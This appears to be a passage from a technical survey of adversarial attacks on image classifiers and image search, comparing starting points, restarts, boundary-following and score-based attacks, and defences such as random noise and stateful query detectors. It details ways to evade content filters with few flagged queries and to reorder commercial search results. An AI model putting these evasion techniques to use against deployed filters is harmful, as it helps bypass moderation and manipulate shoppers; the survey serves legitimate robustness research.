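*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested the first explanation by training a model on PGD perturbations with every value pushed to +$\varepsilon$ or −$\varepsilon$. This should have done harm if variety were essential, but the paper reports that the experiment refuted the idea. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore prefer the second explanation, that FGSM treats the loss as linear and this approximation is better over a shorter distance. They also found that a random start does not prevent the collapse when $\varepsilon$ is larger.

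Other work partly supports them. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM training from zero avoids the collapse if the step is small, for example 4/255. But perturbation length can't be the only factor. A later method, N-FGSM, starts from noise at least as wide as the ball, takes a full step of $\varepsilon$ and doesn't clip the perturbation, which makes its perturbations at least 15% longer than FGSM's. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-in-Batch*, nevertheless credit it with avoiding the collapse.

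*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead argues that what matters is whether the model can recover once the collapse begins. Its experiment trained a model with FGSM from zero and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse started. That model became robust, while the usual random-start training collapsed after about 15,000 batches. In the tests of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start postponed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. Together, the results suggest that a random start delays the collapse and that several other measures can too. The dispute is about training a defence. It gives an attacker a reason to avoid a single step from zero against a model trained on exactly that step, but it is much less relevant to attacks with many steps.

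### Restarts

An attacker with gradients can run PGD from several random points and keep the best result for each image. This practice became standard with the version of PGD that Aleksander Madry and colleagues used in 2017. Wong and colleagues explain that each run follows only the local slope of a loss with many peaks, so extra starts usually find a higher peak.

Using more random starts makes a very large difference on some models. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested a handwritten-digit model trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes, using $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.5. Its robust accuracy was 69.2% with one random start, 51.3% with 10 and 36.0% with 100. On another digit model, whose defence had already been broken, robust accuracy was 62.4% with one start and 4.1% with 10,000. Both are cases of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients,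 reduced robust accuracy to 2.4% on the first model and 6.1% on the second, in one run each.

Recent papers find smaller effects. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes random restarts as only a marginal improvement. Its method detects when PGD starts repeating the same points, as BIM does in the one-value example, and then stops or jumps to a new random start. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two kinds of vision transformer and found that three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate but didn't change the models' ranking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also uses three random starts to measure robustness. These results are all about adding more random starts, so they don't settle whether a single run should start from a random point or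 from zero.

### Starts with different outputs

A uniform random start in the ball may give almost the same network outputs as the original image (a zero start). Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, compared a robust CIFAR-10 model's raw scores at different starting points. The average distance between two sets of scores was 0.38 for uniform random starts and 6.41 for their own method.

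Output Diversified Initialisation gives each label a random weight between −1 and 1. It then takes two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the scores, and PGD continues from the resulting image. Each restart draws new weights, so one run might start from an image with high scores for "dog" and "ship" and another from an image with a high score for "frog".

Both methods used 20 restarts and the same number of gradient computations. The figures are robust accuracies on models trained to resist attacks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

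| Data set | Uniform random starts | Output Diversified Initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gains are at most 1.6 percentage points, but obtaining such differences in other ways takes a lot of computation. A tuned version reached 44.00% on CIFAR-10 with 3,000 gradient steps per image, while the best earlier attack needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%. The better starts also reduced the Carlini & Wagner attack's average perturbation on ImageNet from 1.58 to 1.32.

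### Score-based attacks from the original image

NES, the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues, starts from the original image, estimates the gradient at the current image and steps along it. It is named after natural evolution strategies, the statistical method behind the estimate. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker tries the direction (1, −0.5) with a length factor of 0.01. $S$ rises from −1.2 to −1.19, a slope of 1 in that direction. The direction (0.5, 1) raises $S$ to −1.145, a slope of 5.5. Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives (3.75, 5), which points in exactly the same direction as the true slopes, (3, 4). The match is exact because the two directions tried are perpendicular and equally long.

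Gradient estimates from scores are poor in high dimensions. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 100 score differences in random directions give an estimate about 88.5 degrees from the true gradient, and HopSkipJump's estimate from 100 labels is about 88.8 degrees from it. Scores are therefore only slightly more informative than labels collected at the decision boundary. Their main advantage is that the attacker can use them at the original image, so the attack never has to start from a distant one.

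SimBA is simpler still and doesn't estimate a gradient. It takes a set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as the wave patterns used in JPEG compression, and tries them in random order. For each direction, it adds a small fixed step to the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. Otherwise, it tries the opposite step. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ accepted steps of length 0.2 give a perturbation of length $0.2\sqrt{T}$. In tests by Tashiro and colleagues on ResNet-50, the median untargeted perturbation had length 2.95, which corresponds to about 220 accepted steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that each step is small and that later steps can't undo a bad one.

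Tashiro and colleagues also improved SimBA without changing its start. They replaced the wave patterns with directions that change a surrogate model's outputs in random ways. With four surrogates, the average number of queries fell from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones. They also used these directions in the Boundary Attack, which still began from an adversarial image. Its median distance after 10,000 queries fell from 4.30 to 0.57, compared with 1.79 for HopSkipJump. With surrogates trained only on 100 unrelated ImageNet classes, it still fell to 0.98.

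### Why Square Attack begins with stripes

Square Attack, a score-based method from 2019, doesn't start from zero. Its $\ell_\infty$ version covers the original image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each of the three colours by the full limit $\varepsilon$, at random. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a square at a random place in the image.
2. For each colour, set the whole square to +$\varepsilon$ or −$\varepsilon$ at random.
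3. Send one query and keep the change if the correct label's lead over the best wrong label has shrunk.

The squares begin at about 50 by 50 pixels on an ImageNet image and shrink over time. Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations usually change nearly every value by the maximum. Their attack does this from the first query, except for values already close to black or white. They chose stripes because they had found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them.

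They compared four starting patterns on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 0.05. Every version eventually succeeded on every image.

| Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Vertical stripes cut the average number of queries by 20% and the median by more than half. A good start mostly helps with easy images, which need few queries, and has less effect on the hard ones that dominate the average. On VGG-16, another network, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded.

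The shape of the updates mattered more than the start. Even when it started from vertical stripes, the attack averaged 339 queries if it changed scattered pixels, compared with 73 if it changed squares. The start mattered less in the $\ell_2$ version, which averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50 from its standard 5 by 5 grid of patches, 660 from uniform noise and 696 from Gaussian noise.

The $\ell_\infty$ comparison has no zero start, but one would almost certainly have been slower. Each early square covers about 5% of the image, so the first ten would change only about 40% of it even if the attack kept them all. Starting from stripes, the median attack had finished after 11 queries.

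### A gradient-based attack that starts at the boundary

An attacker with full access to the gradients doesn't have to start near the original image. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) adapted the Boundary Attack by replacing its random steps with gradient-based ones. Their attack starts from the closest image in the data set that the model labels differently from the original or, in a targeted attack, gives the target label. A search of at most 10 steps then finds the decision boundary.

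From there, each step uses the gradient to find which way the boundary faces, and treats the boundary as flat. The attack then calculates the point on this flat surface closest to the original, while keeping all colour values valid and the step within a set maximum length. On the two-pixel classifier, where the boundary is flat, a single step from (0.8, 0.4) would reach the closest dog, at (0.544, 0.592), if the maximum length allowed it.

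Brendel and colleagues give two reasons for starting so far away. First, gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, whereas an attack that starts close to the original may have to cross a region where they are misleading. Second, the method has only one setting to tune, the maximum step length, while Carlini & Wagner has to balance the size of the change against its success and PGD needs a limit fixed in advance.

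They tuned each competing attack separately on each model and used 1,000 images. The table shows part of the untargeted results, with robust accuracy for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks and median distance for the $\ell_2$ attacks. Lower values mean a stronger attack in every column.

| Model | PGD | 2019 boundary attack, $\ell_\infty$ | Carlini & Wagner | 2019 boundary attack, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
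| MNIST, trained against PGD | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against PGD | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The gains range from almost nothing on CIFAR-10 to a distance nearly three times shorter on MNIST. On MNIST, though, the gap to other attacks was smaller than it appears from the table. DDN, another gradient-based attack, had a median distance of 1.59, and a version of PGD with a different update rule reached 53.4%.

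The distant start puts the boundary attack at only a small disadvantage. PGD is slightly ahead for the first few queries, while the boundary attack is still searching for its starting point, but falls behind after about ten. The $\ell_2$ version of the boundary attack nearly converges in 10 to 20 queries, where Carlini & Wagner often needs several hundred. These tests compare whole attacks, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the start rather than the better steps.

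### A score-based attack that walks to the boundary

GSBA, which Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, introduced, makes the opposite combination. It starts at the original image, as NES does, and then follows the decision boundary, as CGBA does. The $K$ refers to versions that replace the classifier's top $K$ labels at once. The attack has three stages:

1. Send 30 slightly altered copies of the image, using smooth low-frequency noise. Weight each change by how much it helps the wrong label's score, and add them up to estimate the gradient. Take a long step in that direction, and repeat until the label changes.
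2. Run a boundary search between this point and the original.
3. Estimate which way the boundary faces, again weighting each query by its score, and search along CGBA's semicircle for a closer point. Repeat with larger batches.

Walking from the original image gives a much better starting point than a picture of the target class. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the walk reached the boundary at a median distance of 9.8 after a median of about 1,800 queries. CGBA-H, a label-only attack that started from a target picture, was still at 21.8 after 5,000 queries in a separate test on the same network with different images. Reza and colleagues also ran their attack from the usual label-only starts, a random direction for untargeted attacks and a target picture for targeted ones. Starting with the walk gave clearly smaller perturbations in both cases.

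They compared the complete attack with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, again using ResNet-50. The table shows success rates within an $\ell_2$ limit.

| Goal and limit | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1 | Square Attack | 26.5% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 71.2% |
| | GSBA | 29.2% | 61.4% | 76.8% | 84.5% |
| Untargeted, 4 | Square Attack | 75.2% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
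| | GSBA | 74.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Targeted, 4 | Square Attack | – | 19.3% | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| | GSBA | – | 36.3% | 71.6% | 92.2% |

At 1,000 queries, the untargeted attacks have about the same success rate. Following the boundary has an advantage with more queries, tighter perturbation limits and targeted attacks. In targeted attacks at 10,000 queries, GSBA's success rate is twice that of Square Attack. This fits how the two attacks work. Square Attack perturbs the image by the full amount allowed from the first query and stops at the first success, which is hard to beat when the limit is loose. GSBA keeps shrinking its perturbation after the label has changed, so it gains most when the limit is tight.

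## Why attacks on image search start from zero

When a shopper uploads a photo, an image search service returns a ranked list of similar products, usually only the first few dozen, rather than a label or a set of scores. An attacker who alters the photo can learn from each new list only while the products that matter to the attack are still on it. For this reason, Mo Zhou and colleagues argue in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* that attacks on rankings should start from the unmodified photo.

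### The Order Attack

The Order Attack slightly changes a photo uploaded to an image search service so that certain products appear in the attacker's chosen order. The products stay near the top of the list, and only their relative order changes. Shoppers click most on the products they see first, so even a small change in order can shift sales. For example, an attacker could set up a web page that seems to promote a best-selling product but uses doctored photos of it. A shopper who searches with one of these photos would see two rival products first.

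The service uses a neural network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together, and sorts its catalogue by distance from the embedding of the uploaded photo. Altering the photo moves its embedding, which changes these distances. Some orders are impossible; for example, if the embeddings of products A, B and C lie on a straight line with B in the middle, B can never be the furthest of the three from the photo. Zhou and colleagues therefore count how many pairs of products are in the right order, instead of requiring the whole order to be right.

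The attacker chooses $k$ products from the top of the original list and sees only the first $N$ results. The Short-range Ranking Correlation, written $\tau_S$, gives each pair of chosen products +1 if both are visible and in the wanted order, and −1 if they are in the wrong order or either is missing. The score is the average over all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

The paper's demonstration on JD SnapShop, the Chinese retailer JD's photo search for shoppers, used five products. The service listed them as A, B, C, D, E, and the attacker wanted A, E, D, C, B. The four pairs that include A were already in the order the attacker wanted and the other six were reversed, so the score started at (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. After 200 queries, with no colour value changed by more than 1/255, all ten pairs were in the right order and the score was 1.

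Missing products limit the score, however well the attack orders the rest. With five chosen products, the highest possible scores are:

| Chosen products still visible | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.8 |
| 1 or 0 | −1 |

### The case against a random start

An appendix to the paper says that the perturbation should "always" start at zero because "random initialization is harmful". When the attacker sees only the list, the argument has four steps:

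1. Random noise moves the photo's embedding away from its original place.
2. Other products are now closer to it, and the chosen ones drop off the visible list.
3. Once at most one is left, the score is −1, and every slightly different photo also scores −1.
4. The attack estimates a gradient from differences in the score, and there are none.

The attacks that did best in the paper were NES, which estimates a gradient from random changes to the image, and SPSA, a similar method in which each change moves every value up or down by the same amount. Each step uses 50 random changes, weighted by their scores. If all 50 score −1, the estimate is noise. Both attacks use only the signs of the estimate, so they still take a full step, but in a random direction.

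When the search uses the unmodified photo, all the chosen products are visible in the results. If the attacker picks the wanted order at random, the starting score is zero on average. With five products, swapping two neighbours changes the score by 0.2, so the attacker can measure small steps towards the wanted order.

The reason is different for an attacker with full access to the model, who sees the whole ranking and can compute the gradient directly. This attacker's loss has one term for the order of the chosen products and another that keeps them near the top. Without the second term, an attack on shopping photos reached a score of 0.93, but the five products fell to an average rank of 974. Random noise pushes the products down before the attack begins, so the second term starts out large. The attack then has to use steps to undo this, and it may get stuck before it does.

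The paper's gradient-based attack takes 24 steps of 1/255. If the limit is 16/255, a uniform random start moves each value by 8/255 on average, and undoing that would take eight steps, a third of the total. If the limit is 2/255, it would take about one step.

### What the experiments show about noise

The appendix gives an argument for starting from zero but no experiment comparing zero starts with random ones. Other experiments in the paper test parts of the argument. The table below shows average scores on Stanford Online Products, a collection of photos from eBay, with five chosen products and 1,000 queries. The attacks searched a grid of 32 by 32 pixels instead of the full image.

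| Visible results | Attack | Limit 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | NES | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50 | NES | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 5 | NES | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| 5 | SPSA | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

With the whole ranking visible, NES does better when it may change the photo more. With only five results visible, allowing larger changes lowers its score from 0.185 to 0.030, so the share of pairs in the right order falls from 59% to about 52%, where chance would give 50%. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so the best possible score cannot fall. The search must be failing to find better changes that exist, as expected when products drop off the list. But every run in the table started from zero, so we can't tell from it how much worse a random start would be.

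SPSA is hardly affected, probably because its test changes are smaller. It moves each value by 2/255 whatever the limit. NES draws its noise with a spread of twice the limit and cuts off anything beyond the limit. This leaves a typical change of about 86% of the limit, compared with 58% for a uniform random start. So although NES starts at the original photo, its first 50 queries are at least as far from the photo as a random start would be. Zhou and colleagues chose this noise level in a test with the whole ranking visible, where no product could drop out. In their settings, SPSA's changes are smaller than those of NES at every limit above 2/255, although they suggest that SPSA benefits from larger random changes. A zero start therefore seems to help only if the test queries also stay close to the photo.

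The paper also reports how random noise alone affects the ranking. In tests on two data sets, an attack tried 1,000 independent random perturbations and kept the one with the best score. The table gives the average rank of the five chosen products under that perturbation. Ranks start at 0, so the average is 2.0 before the attack. The last column covers 50 trials per limit on JD SnapShop, which shows 50 results.

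| Limit | Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) | Stanford Online Products | Chosen products left on JD SnapShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2.1 | 2.6 | Nearly all |
| 4/255 | 2.3 | 8.5 | Usually 1 to 3 |
| 8/255 | 3.0 | 85.8 | Usually 0 or 1 |
| 16/255 | 7.7 | 649.7 | Almost none |

How much a random start harms the attack depends heavily on the perturbation limit and the dataset. On JD SnapShop, noise of 8/255 or more usually gives a score of exactly −1, so a random start of that size would give the attacker no change in score to guide the search. On Fashion-MNIST, a list of 50 results would probably still show all five products even at 16/255. The ranks behind these estimates come from the best of 1,000 perturbations, so a typical one might do somewhat better or worse.

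For JD SnapShop, Zhou and colleagues recommend limits of 1/255 or 2/255. Random noise that small leaves nearly all the chosen products visible, so their argument is weakest at the limits they recommend. Bing Visual Search was less sensitive to small changes, so the attack needed a limit of 8/255 there. With five products, it reached an average score of 0.452 after 100 queries. The advice to always start from zero therefore seems too strong, although a zero start has no downside and is safer when the list is short or the limit is large.

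### Two kinds of random start

Zhou and colleagues contrast their zero start with classification attacks that begin with a random vector, citing the Boundary Attack as their example. But the Boundary Attack's noise lies far outside the allowed ball, while a random start for the Order Attack would have to stay inside it.

The Boundary Attack's starting noise must also already be misclassified. The equivalent for the Order Attack would be any picture that already makes the service list the chosen products in the wanted order, which random noise would almost never do. A small random perturbation of the photo does not already produce that order, and is closer to the random start of PGD, the gradient-based attack.

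Both attacks need to search where small changes affect the answer. The Boundary Attack searches along the decision boundary, and the Order Attack searches near the original photo. Further from the photo, the chosen products drop out of the search results and the score stays at −1.

Ilyas and colleagues faced the same problem with a classifier that returned scores for only the top few labels. In a targeted attack, the target label is usually missing from that list at the original image. They therefore started from a picture of the target class and moved it towards the original while keeping the target label on the list.

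### Later attacks on retrieval

Some attacks aim to make results fall off the list. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) is designed to make a search service return none of its original top 16 results. Every result that disappears is progress, so the argument against random starts doesn't apply, but the attack still starts from the unmodified image. Its score adds up the original results that survive, with more weight on the highest-ranked ones. If the score doesn't change after a step, the attack doubles the length of its test changes, which helps it escape flat feedback near the start.

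They compared it with three label-only attacks that start from an irrelevant picture and whose only feedback is whether the attack has succeeded. The table shows success rates with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Query budget | Birds | Online products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 10,000 | 4% | 28.8% | 94.8% |
| Sign-OPT | 10,000 | 0% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 10,000 | 0% | 42.0% | 47.2% |
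| QAIR | 200 | 69% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| QAIR without rank weights or surrogate | 200 | 1% | 48.0% | 31.0% |

QAIR was far more efficient, but much of its advantage came from things other than its starting point. It also used a surrogate model trained on the answers to 1,111 queries. Without the surrogate and the weighting by rank, it did little better than the label-only attacks on the bird data set, though it still needed far fewer queries on the other two. That version also used the number of original results that remained, which the label-only attacks did not have, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

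Other attacks handle the same coarse feedback differently. *DAIR* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) smooths the score so that it changes gradually, and reports successful attacks on Bing Visual Search and the Face++ face search with several hundred queries. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) attacks a text search by replacing words with synonyms, starting from the unmodified question. It aims to push the original passages down the list, so it counts a passage that drops out as fully removed. *Visual Inception* (2026) adapts the Boundary Attack to retrieval using only whether the service retrieved the image, so it again needs a starting point that already succeeds.

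Two recent papers looked at the choice of start more directly, but for different tasks. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) began with a white canvas and changed one colour value at a time, keeping each change that made the image's embedding more similar to a chosen target. In tests with CLIP and 1,000 ImageNet captions, the finished image was closest to the intended caption 94.1% of the time, although fewer than 1% of its values had changed. After testing different starts, they credited low-entropy canvases (those with little variety) rather than random initialisation. But their attack always has access to the exact similarity score and has no original photo to stay close to, so neither of Zhou and colleagues' objections to noise applies.

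Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, studied attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These attacks use surrogate models to move one image's embedding towards another's, and normally start from random noise inside the allowed ball. The researchers trained a generator to produce a better starting perturbation from the two images. Averaged over six models, this raised the success rates of three attacks by 7.4 to 15.3 percentage points. With the learned start, one of the attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time after 50 steps, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from noise. They attribute the slow progress from noise to its lack of information about either image. A zero start also lacks this information, so the result favours learned starts but doesn't show whether zero would beat noise.

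## When queries are flagged, monitored or answered with noise

Most papers on black-box attacks count every query equally, whichever label comes back. But a website that filters indecent images may suspend an account after rejecting several of its pictures, while accepted pictures have no consequence. The number of rejections depends on which side of the decision boundary the attacker works from. A service can also make its answers slightly random, or watch for the long runs of similar images that most attacks send.

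### The price of a flagged query

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier gives it a label that the attacker is trying to escape. Only the classifier's answer counts, so a harmless photo of a puppy can be flagged by mistake, and a successful adversarial image is never flagged. They write the cost of an attack as

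$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one. Facebook's published rules allow 1,000 photos in one album but restrict an account for a day after seven violations. From rules like these, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

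If an attack is measured by its flagged queries, queries in the adversarial region count for less than queries on the original image's side of the boundary. Score-based attacks that start from the original image have every query flagged until they succeed, but the total can still be small. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50, so about 72 would have been flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt, however, that a security filter would return scores at all.

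Label-only attacks start on the side of the boundary where queries aren't flagged, but they soon lose this advantage because about half of all small changes near the boundary restore the original label. The researchers ran several of these attacks against ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, treating each image's original label as the flagged one. They counted the queries needed to reach a median $\ell_2$ distance of 10 or a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255.

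| Distance | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| $\ell_2$ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| $\ell_2$ | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| $\ell_2$ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The Boundary Attack has the highest share of flagged queries, even though it starts in the adversarial region and keeps only images inside it. It rejected about five out of six candidates, and each rejected candidate is a flagged query.

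### Approaching the boundary from the cheap side

The attacks rank the same by either count in this table, but the ranking changes when they are redesigned to avoid flagged queries. A binary search for the boundary along a line divided into 10,000 steps takes 13 or 14 queries, about half of which are flagged. An attacker could instead move one step at a time from the adversarial end towards the original image. Only the query that crosses the boundary is then flagged, but the search may take thousands of queries. The paper compares this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break.

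The number of flagged queries depends on the direction of the search. Opt normally measures its first distance by stepping outward from the original image, so every query before the search crosses the decision boundary is flagged. Stepping inward along the same line would produce one flagged query.

With inward searches, Opt needed 686 flagged queries instead of 4,975. This moved it from last among the $\ell_2$ attacks to ahead of HopSkipJump, which needed 953, but it also sent about 1.7 million queries that were not flagged. A version of HopSkipJump that borrows Opt's distance measurements needed about 610 flagged queries and 1.1 million others. By the cost formula, this version is cheaper than ordinary HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. That ratio is within the estimated range, but the researchers think the $\ell_2$ versions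 are probably impractical.

RayS improved more, with a smaller increase in total queries. Its redesigned version cut flagged queries from 244 to about 103, while the total rose from 328 to about 390. The researchers also tested both versions on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable, the original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the new version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. Under a rule like Facebook's, 79 violations would still be enough for 11 one-day restrictions.

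### Models that give different answers to the same image

Some defenders add random noise to the image or inside the network, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. Clear photographs rarely change label, but images near the decision boundary can get almost random labels.

Noisy answers break the accept-or-reject rule of the Boundary Attack, which keeps a candidate after one favourable answer and builds every later step on it. If the model wrongly reports that a candidate is adversarial, the attack moves to it, and most of the candidates it tries next get the original label. Those it accepts are mostly further errors, and each one brings the image closer to the original. The measured distance keeps falling even though the image no longer reliably fools the model.

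A boundary search is also fragile to wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, an ImageNet-sized search has only a 26% chance of getting all 26 answers right. A mistake in one of the first few halvings does the most damage, because it can send the search into a part of the line that contains no boundary.

The starting image can fail too. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the Boundary Attack against RobustNet, a CIFAR-10 network that adds noise before every convolutional layer. The attack drew uniform noise and moved from the original image towards it until the label changed. Only about 20% of these starting images were still adversarial when the main part of the attack began. This is probably partly because the search stops at the first wrong answer, which tends to come early, at a point where the model has made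 an unusual mistake. Starting from pure noise, far beyond the boundary, would probably have been more reliable.

Dziedzic and Krishnan then repeated the starting step until every image in the batch was adversarial. The attack still failed after 25,000 iterations, so bad starts were not the only problem. They suggest that testing each direction several times would help, but the attack already needs many queries, and this would require a few times as many.

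### How much noise a defender needs

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study a simpler defence, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every incoming image. Their theory, which covers score-based attacks, says that the protection depends on the ratio $\alpha$ between the defender's noise and the attacker's own test changes. Their upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to

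$$\left(\alpha + \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

When the defender's noise is as large as the attacker's test changes, the bound is about 6 times as high as without the defence, and when the noise is ten times larger, the bound is about 230 times as high. HopSkipJump sees only labels, but the same comparison suggests why it is so vulnerable to this noise. On an ImageNet image, its test changes can have a length of only about 0.0003, while defensive noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per colour value has a length of about 8.

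The main experiments used score-based attacks on ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The researchers tuned each attack against the defence, including how many times the attack repeated each query to average out the noise. The table shows how often two of the attacks failed.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | NES failed | Square Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
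| No defence | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Added noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| Added noise, after training on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and added noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

Noise reduces accuracy only slightly, but on its own it stops only a minority of attacks. Averaging the answers to repeated queries helped some attacks more than others. In another ImageNet test with a fixed query budget, repeating every query ten times cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES's failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, presumably because the repeats left it with too few steps.

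### An attack built for noisy answers

Label-only attacks can also allow for noise. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) adapted HopSkipJump to models whose answers vary. They tested both attacks on handwritten digits while replacing a share of the labels at random. The table shows the median $\ell_2$ distance divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

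| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers to 5% of queries made HopSkipJump's changes to the image nearly four times as large. Taking the majority of three answers undid most of this increase, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

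PopSkipJump replaces the repeated halving with a statistical search. It assumes that the chance of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, and it uses each answer to update its estimates of where the curve rises, how steeply it rises, and how noisy the answers are. It uses these estimates to calculate how many queries it needs to estimate the boundary's direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. It also uses much larger test changes.

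If each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability $p$, the attack needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many queries for that estimate. This is about 1.2 times as many for an error rate of 5% and 4 times as many for 25%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits against several randomised defences, including noise added to the input and random cropping. The attack found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the defences, and they conclude that these defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. However, at high noise levels the attack could need a million queries. This is compatible with the results of Qin and colleagues, who counted failures within 10,000 queries, because randomness increases the number of queries an attack needs without moving the boundary much further from the image.

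### Watching for similar queries

Stateful defences keep a record of past queries, whereas an ordinary classifier treats each image separately. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes their common design. The service extracts a compact set of features from each incoming image and compares them with the stored features of earlier queries. If any match is too close, the service acts, for example by rejecting the query or banning the account.

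An early version, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses a neural network that places similar pictures close together and flags a query if its average distance to nearby earlier queries is too small. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of the training images would be flagged if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would flag about a thousand of them. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises this detector for resetting after every detection, so that it catches only a small share of an attack's queries. *Blacklight* proposes comparing short fingerprints of the images instead, which is faster.

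Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, use whole sequences of queries to detect attacks. Their system, QPA, links each new query to the most similar earlier one. Harmless queries mostly stay unconnected, while an attack's queries form a large tree, because the attack repeatedly sends a cluster of slightly altered images and then moves to the next point. The paper compares QPA with Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA. The table gives detection coverage on ImageNet, which measures how much of each attack a defence caught.

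| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| Square Attack | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| QEBA | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| SurFree | 5% | 6% | 99% |

The starting point does not explain these differences. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack both start from an adversarial image, yet Blacklight caught 95% of the first and 3% of the second. NES starts from the original image, and Blacklight caught it about as often as it caught HopSkipJump.

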